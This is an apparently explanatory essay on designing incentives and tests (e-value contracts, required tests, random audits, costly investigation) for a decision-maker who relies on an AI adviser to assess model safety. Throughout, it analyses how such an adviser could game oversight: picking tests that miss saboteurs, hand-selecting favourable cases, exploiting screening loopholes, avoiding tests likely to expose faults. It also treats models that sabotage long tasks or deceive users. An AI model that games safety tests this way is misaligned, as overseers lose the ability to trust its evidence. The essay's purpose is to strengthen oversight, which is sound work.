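### When testing a useless product pays

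Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves any drug that passes a test. Effective drugs pass 80% of the time and useless ones 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, testing a useless drug brings in $5 million on average, which is half the cost of the trial, so the company doesn't test it. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing the same drug brings in $50 million on average, $40 million more than the trial costs. Every company with a useless drug then applies. If there are twenty useless drugs for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless.

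Let α be the false-positive rate (the probability that a useless product passes), R the value of approval and C the cost of the trial. Testing a useless product pays if αR is greater than C. To deter such tests, the regulator must keep α at or below C/R, which is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug. Whether a 5% standard is strict enough depends on how much the applicant would gain from approval.

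Bates and colleagues apply this condition to three simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. They assume a low total trial cost of $50 million because a bluffing company would run cheap trials.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which testing a placebo breaks even | Average gain from testing a placebo if approval is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
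| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | $80 billion | −$44 million |
| One trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion | $0 |
| Two trials, at least one successful | 4.94% | about $1 billion | $444 million |

A typical drug earns $1 billion to $10 billion, enough to make bluffing profitable under the loosest rule. The FDA seldom applies a rule that loose, but it did approve aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and wary insurers, which also discourage bluffing.

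*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies, which may find it worthwhile to train and submit many borderline or bad models if they know a regulator's false-positive rate. Automation makes this worse by making tests cheaper. If a test costs a hundredth as much and nothing else changes, its false-positive rate must also fall to a hundredth of what it was to deter the same applicants.

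### A fee in the running example

In the running example, the adviser's best test passes every safe model and 3 in 7 unsafe ones, so the decision-maker's accuracy is 0.70. Suppose the adviser knows which models are safe, but the test's misses are random, so the adviser can't predict which unsafe models will pass. Suppose also that each test costs the adviser half the value it gets from a deployment. Testing an unsafe model then earns the adviser 0.43 of a deployment's value on average and costs it 0.5. The adviser therefore submits only the safe models, which all pass, and accuracy rises to 1.00 with the same test.

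Any fee between 3/7 of a deployment's value and its full value has this effect. Accuracy returns to 0.70 if the fee is lower, because the adviser submits everything, or if it is higher, because the adviser submits nothing.

A fixed fee is not enough to deter an adviser from submitting unsafe models if the adviser also picks the test. If the decision-maker deploys whatever passes, the adviser can switch to a test that misses more unsafe models, until submitting them is profitable again. The fee must rise, or the reward must fall, as the miss rate increases.

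### Rewards built from e-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the product is useless. If 5% of useless products pass a test, scoring a pass as 20 and a fail as 0 gives an e-value, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. If 3 in 7 useless products pass, a pass can score at most 7/3.

Suppose the regulator caps the company's reward at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value. A company that spends $10 million on the 5% test may then earn up to $200 million if the drug passes and nothing if it fails. A useless drug passes at most 5% of the time, so it earns back at most $10 million on average, which only covers the trial. The same limit holds for any e-value the company picks, whatever it believes about its market, because the average e-value of a useless drug is at most 1. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward scheme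 under which useless products never profit on average must be an e-value multiplied by the cost.

*Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out that the average score of useless products determines both whether the evidence is statistically valid and whether entering is profitable. If a score averages at most 1 for useless products, at most one in twenty of them can score 20 or more. An e-value of 20 is therefore at least as hard to reach by luck as a result significant at the 5% level.

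The regulator can let the company propose any e-value. A company that could earn at most R from a trial that costs C does best with an all-or-nothing scheme whose false-positive rate is C/R. That rate is 20% if the company expects to earn five times the cost of the trial, and 2% if it expects to earn fifty times the cost. The regulator doesn't need to know how much the company stands to gain. The cap need not reduce earnings from good drugs by much, because e-values from successive patients multiply, so the evidence for an effective drug tends to grow exponentially with the size of the trial.

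### Applicants who are only doubtful

This guarantee covers only companies that know their drug is useless, and Bates and colleagues concede that companies seldom know this. Under the $200 million cap, a company that thinks its drug has only a 10% chance of working would still gain $15 million on average by testing it. Keeping out every company that expects its drug to fail requires a stricter standard.

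Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, calculate how much stricter the standard must be. A company enters only if it thinks its drug is likely enough to work, which limits the share of approvals that can be false. For the $10 million trial with a $100 million reward, that means at least a 6.7% chance. If every applicant gave its drug only that chance, 47% of approvals would be false, even though no company would test a drug it knew to be useless. To guarantee that at most 10% of approvals are false, the regulator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1.1% (assuming that effective drugs still pass 80% of the time), whereas the simple cost condition allowed a rate of 10%.

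Shi and colleagues also allow for companies that dislike risk. In their FDA example, a trial costs $200 million and approval is worth $25 billion for an effective drug but only $800 million for a useless one. If one success in two trials is enough, up to 89% of approvals could be false when companies are neutral about risk, and up to 78% when they strongly dislike it. If both trials must succeed, these limits fall to 7.2% and 3.5%. Caution among applicants therefore helps the regulator, and an e-value contract still deters cautious companies with useless drugs. It may not deter an applicant that will accept an average loss for a small chance of a large win, and the theory does not guarantee that an AI adviser would be cautious.

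A standard can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose how many patients to enroll and pay for each one. The regulator approves a drug if its p-value (the probability that a drug no better than existing treatments would do at least this well) is below a threshold. At one critical threshold, a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. At any stricter threshold, only companies with better drugs seek approval, so tightening the standard further prevents no false approvals and drives away good drugs, starting with those that are only slightly better than existing ones or have small markets.

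Hossain and colleagues use public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines to show that the customary threshold of 0.05 is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that earns around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the customary one may keep effective drugs off the market. These thresholds are too lenient for applicants who are only guessing, because the estimates assume that companies know how good their drugs are. A strict threshold may also lead an AI adviser to drop good ideas because testing them costs too much, and a decision-maker who sees only what the adviser submits can't count the ideas it dropped.

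### Menus that sort applicants by confidence

A single standard is too strict for confident applicants or too lenient for doubtful ones, so a regulator can offer a choice of tests. Suppose approval is worth 100 to an applicant, who can take a strict test for a fee of 10 or a lenient test for a fee of 30. The strict test passes 50% of effective products and 2% of useless ones, while the lenient test passes 80% and 10%.

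| Applicant's belief that the product works | Average gain from the strict test | Average gain from the lenient test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.4 | 36 | lenient test |
| 30% | 6.4 | 1 | strict test |
| 0% | −8 | −20 | stay out |

The lenient test is worth more to an applicant who is confident in its product, because an effective product benefits most from the higher pass rate. Each applicant's choice therefore reveals its belief and gives it a suitable test. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that a well-designed menu gives the regulator the same balance of errors as if she knew every applicant's belief. If she controls the fees, rewards and thresholds, the menu can cost her almost no more than a single contract. If the market sets the reward, she may be able to sort only some of the applicants.

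This seems to conflict with the finding by Bergemann and colleagues that questioning the adviser doesn't improve on the best quota. But here each answer has a price, so an applicant loses by giving the wrong one. To set the prices, the regulator must know how often effective products and useless ones pass each test. Drug regulators can estimate this from the size of a trial, but safety testers seldom can, so their prices would be guesses.

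### Experiments that change as data arrive

An AI adviser would often run experiments in sequence and decide after each result whether to continue. This breaks an ordinary 5% test, because if the adviser checks after every task and stops at the first significant result, far more than 5% of unsafe models eventually pass. Bates and colleagues have a version for experiments in stages, but it fixes the maximum number of stages in advance. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) removes that limit.

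An e-process is a running score that remains an e-value no matter when the experimenter stops. Suppose an unsafe model behaves well on at most half of the tasks in a test. Start the score at 1, multiply it by 1.5 each time the model behaves well, and halve it each time the model misbehaves. For an unsafe model, each multiplier averages at most 1, so no stopping rule can push the average final score above 1. The probability that an unsafe model's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the reward comes only at the end, a contract deters useless candidates under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

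The decision-maker can also pay in installments as the evidence reaches certain levels. The payments, each divided by the level that triggers it, must add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 10 and levels of 2, 4 and 8, she could pay 16, 4 and 8, or 2, 4 and 64. Both schedules deter useless candidates, but the second saves most of the reward for strong evidence. A developer could use the same arithmetic for a staged release, giving a model more users or more permissions as its score rises. The guarantee covers only the results that enter the score, so it does not help against runs the adviser never discloses.

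### What an AI adviser could stand to lose

An AI adviser pays no fee and earns no profit, but if an outside company supplies it, the decision-maker can put that company's money at stake. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs payments for providers that might secretly switch their customers to a cheaper model. It finds that the best contracts pay in proportion to e-values that stay valid no matter when the customer leaves. A developer that uses its own model as an adviser has no outside company to charge.

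The theory doesn't require rewards or costs to be money. Bates and colleagues count prestige as a reward, and Chugg and colleagues count missed opportunities as part of the entry cost. But the adviser's choices must respond to something scarce, which might be a limited budget of compute or attempts, or the freedom to design later experiments. Both suggestions are inferences from the theory, since these papers study companies and other applicants that pay to enter, not an AI system choosing safety tests for its own developer.

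A limit on attempts has the same effect as a fee only while it forces the adviser to give something up. In the group of ten models, with the same test as in the fee example, an adviser that may submit only three models and knows which are safe submits the three safe ones, because it would give up more than half a deployment by using a slot on an unsafe model. Accuracy is 1.00, and the developer runs three tests instead of ten. With six attempts, the adviser adds three unsafe models and accuracy falls to about 0.87. With ten, it is 0.70. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) extends statistical contracts to dividing limited resources among several applicants, which might suit a developer that shares out compute among many AI advisers.

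The adviser could instead stake its future freedom to design experiments. Chugg and colleagues describe related work by Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan, in which the principal uses future access to testing to influence which projects an agent submits. A developer could similarly let an adviser design its own experiments until one of its candidates fails. If that freedom is worth V to the adviser, it doesn't gain by submitting an unsafe model as long as (1 − α)V is at least αR. With a 5% false-positive rate, the freedom has to be worth only about a nineteenth as much as a deployment. With the test that misses 3 in 7, it has to be worth three quarters as much.

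This threat is useless against an adviser that could achieve all its goals through a single bad release, because it would not care about its later freedom. The threat may also backfire, because an adviser that loses something with every failed test has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to find a fault. A drug regulator is content if a company quietly drops a bad drug, but a safety team needs to know what is wrong with a model in order to fix it.

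Some evidence suggests that current models respond to costs. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four frontier models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before deployments in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. The cost of inspecting and the severity of the possible harm affected their choices more than the probability of that harm did. This casts doubt on the cost condition's assumption that the adviser multiplies the value of approval by the probability of a false pass. If probabilities have little effect on a model's choices, a lower false-positive rate may do little to deter it. Charging for tests might also discourage it from gathering evidence that the decision-maker needs.

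### Whether the test measures what matters

A statistical contract controls how often a useless product passes a given test, but not whether the test measures what the decision-maker cares about. The FDA's accelerated route, for example, allows approval based on proxies for the outcome of interest, so a drug can pass an honestly run, demanding trial and still not help patients.

In the running example, the fee worked because the test's misses were random. Suppose instead that the test consists of conversations, so it always misses the three models that sabotage long tasks. An adviser that knows this gains a full deployment from each saboteur for a fee worth half a deployment, so it submits all three along with the three safe models. All six pass, and accuracy is 0.70 again. Any fee high enough to stop the adviser from submitting the saboteurs would also stop it from submitting the safe models.

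E-values don't solve this problem, because the average score must be at most 1 for every kind of unsafe model. The saboteurs behave exactly like safe models in conversation, so they get the same scores, and a valid e-value based on conversations can't average above 1 for safe models either. The adviser could make the e-value valid by testing only the claim that a model does not deceive users in conversation, but then the contract would not cover sabotage. To tell the saboteurs from the safe models, someone has to choose a test that includes long tasks.

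## Letting the decision-maker choose or randomize the experiments

The decision-maker could choose that test herself. She might require it of every model, pick at random which models or faults to examine, or let the adviser design the test but leave the choice of cases to chance.

### Requiring a test

A floor is a test that the adviser can't leave out, though it can add experiments of its own. Suppose every model in the running example has to take a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. A pass raises the decision-maker's posterior for "safe" to 0.63, and a fail lowers it to 0.10. If she deploys only the models that pass, she is right 80% of the time.

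The adviser may then run more experiments of its choice. If the model passes, it runs none, because she is already going to deploy. If the model fails, the adviser designs a second test that, as before, raises the posterior probability of safety to exactly 0.5 for some of the failed models. She then deploys in another 12% of all cases, but half of those models are unsafe, so the second test creates as many errors as it corrects and her accuracy stays at 0.80.

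| How often the required test is right | Cases deployed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.00 |

A required test that is right less than 70% of the time has no effect at all. She can already be right that often by holding everything back, so a weaker test never changes her mind by itself, and the adviser simply designs its own experiment around it. The bar is higher if a wrong deployment is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. She then deploys only at a posterior of 0.9, and a test that errs equally in both directions has to be right more than 95% of the time before a pass can persuade her. (A test that fails many safe models would still do, provided it passes very few unsafe ones.)

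*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) works out the general case, in which some phases of a trial are fixed and the adviser designs the others. Its example is a start-up that plans its own product demonstrations but must also go through a venture capital firm's screening. The payoffs are the same as in the running example. If the adviser has to choose its experiment before the 80% test runs, it can no longer tailor a second test to the failures. By the paper's method, the adviser then gets 43% of cases deployed instead of 50%, and accuracy is again 0.80.

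Su and colleagues also identify a loophole. Suppose a company has a perfect but expensive test and uses it only on models that the adviser's screening flags as doubtful. The adviser flags four unsafe models and clears the other six, of which three are safe and three are not. The expensive test is then used only on models that would have been rejected anyway, and accuracy is 0.70. Su and colleagues prove that with two states, an adviser who controls the screening has as much freedom as if no test were required, as long as one screening result leads to no informative test.

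A milder version of the loophole appears when both branches lead to a real test but one test is weaker. Suppose the screening sends each model to a test that is right either 80% or 70% of the time. The adviser's best plan is to send a fifth of the cases to the weaker test, after raising the posterior for those cases to 0.7. The decision-maker is then willing to deploy even after a fail, so the weaker test's result doesn't affect her decision. Her accuracy is 0.78, lower than if every model had taken the better test. A floor should therefore apply to every model, or at least to models that the adviser doesn't pick.

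### Checking a random share of cases

Testing every model takes time, so a developer might prefer to check only some of them, but thoroughly. Suppose the decision-maker runs a perfect check on a random quarter of the models. She is always right about those and right 70% of the time about the rest, so her accuracy is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.775.

The threat of a check doesn't improve the adviser's experiment, even though the threat of an audit usually makes people behave better. If the decision-maker checks a model, the check settles her decision and the adviser's experiment is irrelevant. If she doesn't, the adviser faces the same problem as before, so the same experiment is still best for it. Checks also can't show that the adviser misreported, because a pass means only that a model has an even chance of being safe. Finding an unsafe model among the passes is consistent with what the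 adviser reported.

She can still do better with the same number of checks by checking only models that passed the adviser's test, since those that failed are certainly unsafe. She then catches an unsafe model half of the time, and her accuracy rises to 0.825.

Checking can even make matters worse when many people decide separately whether to check. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) finds that when checking becomes easier for a mass audience, the sender's best public experiment becomes strictly less informative. People check more when public beliefs are strong, so the sender does better by keeping the evidence vague. A single decision-maker who fixes her rate of checking in advance doesn't have this problem.

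### When the adviser makes claims

Random checks do deter an adviser that knows the truth and makes claims about it. Suppose the adviser knows which of the ten models are safe and has to label each one. The decision-maker picks one model at random from those labeled "safe" and tests it without error. If it is safe, she deploys every model with that label; otherwise, she holds back the whole batch.

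An honest adviser gets three models deployed. If it also labels k unsafe models "safe," it could get 3 + k deployed, but the batch passes the check with probability only 3/(3 + k). On average it still gets three, so lying gains it nothing, and with two checks lying makes it worse off. Accuracy is 1.00 with one or two checks per ten models, compared with 0.775 for two and a half checks per ten when the adviser made no claims. The decision-maker's threat to hold back the batch is believable because, once she has caught the adviser lying, the other labels may be uninformative, and with a prior of 0.3 she would hold those models back anyway.

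This is a special case of a theorem in Carroll and Egorov's *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019). In their example, a firm wants to know a programmer's skill at both mathematics and coding but can test only one, so it lets the candidate set the odds of each test. A candidate who scores 6 in mathematics and 3 in coding should ask for the mathematics test with probability 2/3. The firm then tests one skill and works out the other from the odds he asked for, which gives a total of 9 either way. If he asks for even odds instead, to suggest that he is equally good at both, the firm credits him with a total of 12 when it tests mathematics and 6 when it tests coding. The average is still 9, so he gains nothing by misrepresenting his skills.

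The trick works because the candidate's skills add up. Carroll and Egorov show that it fails when the skills are complements, for instance when the candidate is worth only as much as his weaker skill. The firm would have to test mathematics every time to stop someone who is bad at it from claiming to be good at both skills. It would also have to test coding every time for the same reason, and it can't do both.

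Safety is usually like the second case, because a model is safe only if it behaves well everywhere. Across a batch of models, by contrast, the value to the adviser adds up, because each deployment is worth something to it whatever happens to the others. Suppose the decision-maker can check either a model's conversations or its long tasks, but not both. The ten models are again three safe ones, three saboteurs and four deceivers, and the deceivers do their long tasks properly.

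Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) gives a way to find the best the decision-maker can do. In a group of one safe model, one saboteur and one deceiver, the adviser can make the same case for all three, and a single check exposes only one of the two unsafe models. So under any rule, random or not, the error probabilities for the three models add up to at least 1. The ten models contain three such groups, so she makes at least three errors on average. Her accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.70, which is what she gets by ignoring the adviser. If she does check both kinds of behavior, on one or two models per batch, the batch rule works again.

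Where the standard is less strict, random checks of a single model can help. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a case has three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval if at least two are good. The listener asks the speaker to name two good aspects and checks one of them at random. She is wrong in 1.5 cases out of 8 on average, compared with 2 out of 8 under the best rule without randomization. Speakers with only one good aspect still claim to have two, and the check misses the false claim half of the time.

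In other examples, randomizing doesn't help. In one, a case has two scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deserves approval when they sum to at least 1. The decision-maker does best by letting the speaker choose which score to show and approving if it is at least 2/3. This rule is wrong one time in six. Checking a random score against the speaker's claim is wrong one time in four, which is no better than looking at the first score and ignoring the speaker.

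The batch rule also depends on how well the adviser knows its models. In the original persuasion game, the adviser doesn't know which models are safe, so it has no such knowledge to report or misreport. If an honest adviser gets one "safe" label in ten wrong, a single check will lead the developer to hold back an honestly labeled batch one time in ten. A developer would probably want to hold back the batch only after a second failure, which would require more checks.

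### Drawing the test at random

Instead of choosing models at random, the decision-maker could choose the test at random. In the group of ten, choosing randomly between a conversation test and a long-task test doesn't help her. The conversation test misses the saboteurs and the long-task test misses the deceivers, so her accuracy is 0.70 either way. If she requires both tests, her accuracy is 1.00.

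A late draw also helps because the adviser can't prepare for it. Suppose the adviser also helps to train the model and can patch any one of ten kinds of misbehavior before testing begins. If it knows which kind the decision-maker will test, it patches that one and the model passes. If she draws the test at random after the patch, a model with five remaining faults fails half of the time, but a model with one remaining fault fails only one time in ten. The draw is therefore a poor defense against models that are dangerous in one narrow way, and those are the models for which a developer most needs to know what to require.

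### Randomizing inside a test

Even when everyone agrees on the test, someone has to choose the cases. Suppose a model misbehaves on a tenth of the tasks in a large pool. An adviser that knows which tasks those are can pick fifty others and report no misbehavior. If the decision-maker picks fifty tasks at random instead, the probability of seeing no misbehavior is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If the model misbehaves on only one task in a hundred, the decision-maker needs about 300 random tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

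Randomization is hard to justify for an experimenter who wants only to satisfy herself. Given her prior, some particular set of cases is the most informative, and a random draw can at best pick that set by luck. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Theory of Experimenters* that such an experimenter, or one who gives only a little weight to other people's doubts, generally does best with a non-random design.

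Randomization is optimal in their theory because the experimenter faces a sceptical audience. For any fixed design, there may be a sceptic who thinks that the omitted cases are the ones that matter. With a random design, every sceptic expects, before the draw, that the final decision will be nearly as good as possible. The expected shortfall in the success rate is at most 1/√N, where N is the number of cases. In the paper's illustration, the sceptic who is most pessimistic about a fixed design expects a shortfall of at least 1/8. If the experimenter gives sceptics half of the weight, a random design is sure to be better once there are more than 256 cases. If she gives them a tenth of the weight, it is sure to be better once there are more than 6,400.

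A decision-maker who relies on an AI adviser is in the sceptic's position, because she can't tell whether the adviser left out the cases that matter. She needs real randomness, since a sceptic can find fault with a method that only looks arbitrary. For example, Banerjee and colleagues mention assigning treatments by alphabetical order or time of day, which both leave a pattern that might matter.

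Randomization seems to have grown out of distrust. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) traces it to disputes such as the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont's challenge to his rivals in the seventeenth century. He proposed to divide several hundred sick people by lot, treat half of them without bloodletting, leave the rest to his opponents, and count the funerals, with 300 florins at stake. Each side would have wanted the healthier patients, and casting lots was a fair way to divide them.

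Di Tillio and colleagues distinguish three ways a biased researcher can interfere with a trial. He can choose favorable subjects or sites (selective sampling), put the healthier subjects in the treatment group (selective assignment), or run several trials and report the best. In safety research, an adviser might sample the tasks on which a model behaves well, or test a new safeguard on the easier tasks and use the harder ones as the comparison. Researchers do subvert random assignment, for example by holding sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient will get. One review that Di Tillio and colleagues cite found that reported effects were 40% larger in trials that didn't conceal the assignment properly.

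Yet a decision-maker who expects such interference isn't always worse off, because the researcher's choices reflect what he knows. Selective assignment can help a demanding evaluator by reducing the noise in the comparison between the two groups. Selective sampling hurts a demanding evaluator but can help one who is easily satisfied, because a bad result from a hand-picked site is strong evidence against the treatment.

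Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested the case of selective sampling in the laboratory. A treatment works or fails at each of two sites, with even odds. The researcher runs a trial at one site, and the evaluator then decides whether to approve the treatment for both. Approval gives her the average effect (0, 0.5 or 1) minus a known cost. In some rounds the researcher secretly learned the truth about one site beforehand. His best strategy was to run the trial there if the treatment worked and to try the other site if it didn't. The theory gives these payoffs:

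| Cost of approving | Evaluator's payoff, site chosen blindly | Evaluator's payoff, researcher has peeked | Approval rate, blind | Approval rate, peeked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Subjects playing researchers mostly did what the theory predicts. Evaluators strayed from the theory, but they did gain from the peeking when they leaned toward approval or were roughly neutral, and lost when they leaned against approval. Researchers always gained, even where a wary evaluator should, in theory, have stopped approving altogether. This suggests that evaluators didn't discount the results enough. People who decide whether to release AI models ought to lean against approval, and for evaluators who do, both the theory and the experiment support taking the choice of sample away from the researcher.

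The value of random sampling also depends on the shape of the noise. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a random result with the best of several results when the evaluator knows how many there were. If the noise is normal (bell-shaped), the best result is more informative, because the best of ten draws varies about 40% less than a single draw and the evaluator can subtract the expected exaggeration. If the noise is exponential, with a long upper tail, the best of ten varies about 25% more than a single draw, and she is worse off. Uncertainty about the number of draws also tends to hurt her. An AI adviser might run a test ten times or ten thousand, so that number is hard to guess, and random sampling is the safer policy unless she has a complete log of the runs.

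### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence on taking these choices away from an interested party comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) instead assigned auditors to some of the plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

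Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For airborne particulates, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

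These effects are large, but the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so comparing the two groups of plants can't show how much each one contributed. Also, most of the problem was false reporting, which the adviser in the running example never does. The trial is therefore better evidence for the value of checking claims than for the value of choosing experiments.

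A developer could copy parts of it by assigning each safety assessment at random to one of several AI systems from different makers, and having people or other systems repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would help little if all of the systems had the same bias, and central payment has no obvious counterpart for a developer's own model. The fall in pollution suggests another benefit. If developers know that they can't influence the test, they may put more effort into making their models safe. The running example leaves this out because it fixes the share of safe models at 30%.

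### When the decision-maker knows less than the adviser

If the adviser understands the models far better than the decision-maker does, a decision-maker who chooses the tests herself will choose worse ones. For example, she might require a conversation test because she has never heard of a model that sabotages long tasks.

Such a mistake does less harm than it seems to, provided the adviser can still run its own experiments. In the running example, requiring a useless test leaves her accuracy at 0.70 and wastes the time the test takes. The mistake is more serious if her test replaces the adviser's. Suppose the adviser is well-meaning and would have run a test that is right 95% of the time. If she allows only her own test, which is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 0.15 lower. If she requires her test but lets the adviser add the better one, she loses only time. The objection is therefore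 much stronger against a decision-maker who chooses all the experiments than against one who requires some and lets the adviser add others.

She may also need to know less than the objection assumes. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, study a decision-maker facing an agent who has private information and can choose how to produce evidence. They give conditions under which she can tell what evidence to ask for just from what each kind of agent can produce, whatever the two sides want and whatever her prior is. In their example, an employee can show an employer all of her output or only part of it, and the employer should always ask for all of it. Similarly, a decision-maker needs no expertise to ask for a thousand runs of a test instead of a hundred, or for the final version of a model instead of an early snapshot, though she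 does need expertise to choose between a test for deception and a test for sabotage.

As a compromise, the decision-maker could draw several random assignments and let the adviser use its knowledge to pick one. Experimenters already do something similar when they redraw a random assignment until the groups look balanced. Banerjee and colleagues show that if someone draws K random assignments and chooses among them before seeing any outcomes, the shortfall in the success rate is at most 2√(ln K / N). With 10,000 cases and 20 draws, that is about 0.035, compared with 0.01 for a single draw. The bound holds whatever the person choosing cares about, so it would also apply when the adviser chooses.

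The bound rises slowly with K, but the number of draws still needs a limit. An adviser that can redraw until it gets the assignment it wants is effectively choosing the assignment. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the protection is gone by the time K reaches 2^N. For a large test, that is too many draws to make, but a test with 20 cases would need only about a million, which software can make in seconds.

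A random draw or a short list can include only tasks that someone has written. If the adviser wrote the pool and included only conversations, even a random sample will miss every saboteur. The decision-maker has to add tasks from elsewhere, and to do that she needs to learn how models fail from a source other than the adviser.

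## Gathering information that the adviser does not control

A decision-maker who does some research of her own may find faults that the adviser's tests leave out. If she investigates whenever the adviser's evidence is weak, the adviser also has a reason to supply better evidence. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, extend the persuasion game so that the decision-maker can pay for an investigation after seeing the adviser's result and before she decides.

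### The threat of an investigation

Suppose the decision-maker can find out for certain whether a model is safe, at a cost of c, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth. If a model passes the adviser's test and her posterior probability that it is safe is p, deploying at once is worth p to her, while investigating first is worth 1 − c. She investigates whenever p is below 1 − c.

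With an investigation cost of 0.1, the adviser's old test leaves the decision-maker's posterior at 0.5, so she now investigates every model that passes and deploys only the safe ones, which are 30% of all models. The adviser does better with a stricter test that raises her posterior to 0.9, because she is then just willing to deploy without investigating. She deploys one model in three and investigates none, and her accuracy is 0.967.

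| Cost of a perfect investigation | Posterior the adviser must reach | Accuracy | Payoff after costs if the adviser keeps its old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.984 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.967 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.871 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If an investigation costs 0.5 or more, she would rather deploy at even odds, so her threat to investigate is not credible. If it costs 0.1, even a biased adviser is useful to her. Without an adviser, she would investigate every model, and her payoff would be 0.90 after costs.

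She would get the same accuracy of 0.967 by promising a threshold of 0.9, but here she doesn't have to promise anything. At a posterior of 0.8, deploying is worth 0.80 to her and investigating is worth 0.90, so the adviser can expect her to investigate. She also does well against an adviser that ignores the threat, as the last column of the table shows, whereas a threshold that the adviser ignores leaves her at 0.70. Checks on a random share of models had no such effect on the adviser's experiment, because better evidence did not make a check less likely.

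Competitive pressure weakens the threat to investigate but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose again that any release brings the developer a private gain of 0.5. If the developer can investigate at a cost of 0.1, the adviser has to bring the developer's posterior to 0.8, and the developer's accuracy is 0.925, compared with 0.30 if the developer can neither investigate nor make a promise.

High stakes strengthen the threat of investigation. If deploying an unsafe model loses 9 and deploying a safe one gains 1, a decision-maker with the same investigation cost of 0.1 investigates unless her posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 0.989.

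### Investigations of any size

Matysková and Montes prove that the adviser can always do at least as well by heading off the decision-maker's own investigation as by letting it happen. The adviser can include whatever she would have found out in its own experiment for free. She then reaches the same beliefs and makes the same decisions, so the adviser loses nothing and she saves the cost of investigating.

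Their proof assumes that she can investigate as much or as little as she likes, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty she removes. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0.69 at even odds and zero at certainty. Her cost is λ times the average fall in entropy. In the running example, the adviser then has to bring her posterior to 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)).

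If λ is 1, that posterior is 0.73 and her accuracy is 0.89. A complete investigation starting from even odds would cost her 0.69, and the threat would not influence the adviser if that were her only option. But she could also do partial research that moved her from even odds to either 0.73 or 0.27, which would cost only 0.11, and the adviser has to take that into account. A developer whose staff can spend two days on a suspicious result is therefore in a stronger position than one that can only commission a full audit.

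With two states and two decisions, making investigation easier never hurts the decision-maker in this model, as long as the adviser can gain from persuading her. The adviser never benefits from easier investigation, however many states and decisions there are.

The threat depends on an ability she seldom uses, and such abilities tend to decay. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) analyzes a related effect, in which firms and consumers gather less information themselves when a central bank publishes more precise information. A developer whose adviser always brings convincing evidence may similarly let its own investigators go. If this raises the developer's cost from 0.1 to 0.3, its accuracy falls from 0.967 to 0.871.

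### When cheaper investigation makes her worse off

When the decision-maker has more than two options, the threat can backfire. Matysková and Montes show this with an "extreme" player and a "conservative" one, who agree on the direction to take but not on how far to go. In an AI version, the decision might be how to change a model's permissions. The options are −2 (shut it down), −1 (restrict it), 0 (change nothing), 1 (allow it more) and 2 (allow it everything). The model is equally likely to be untrustworthy (state −1) or trustworthy (state 1).

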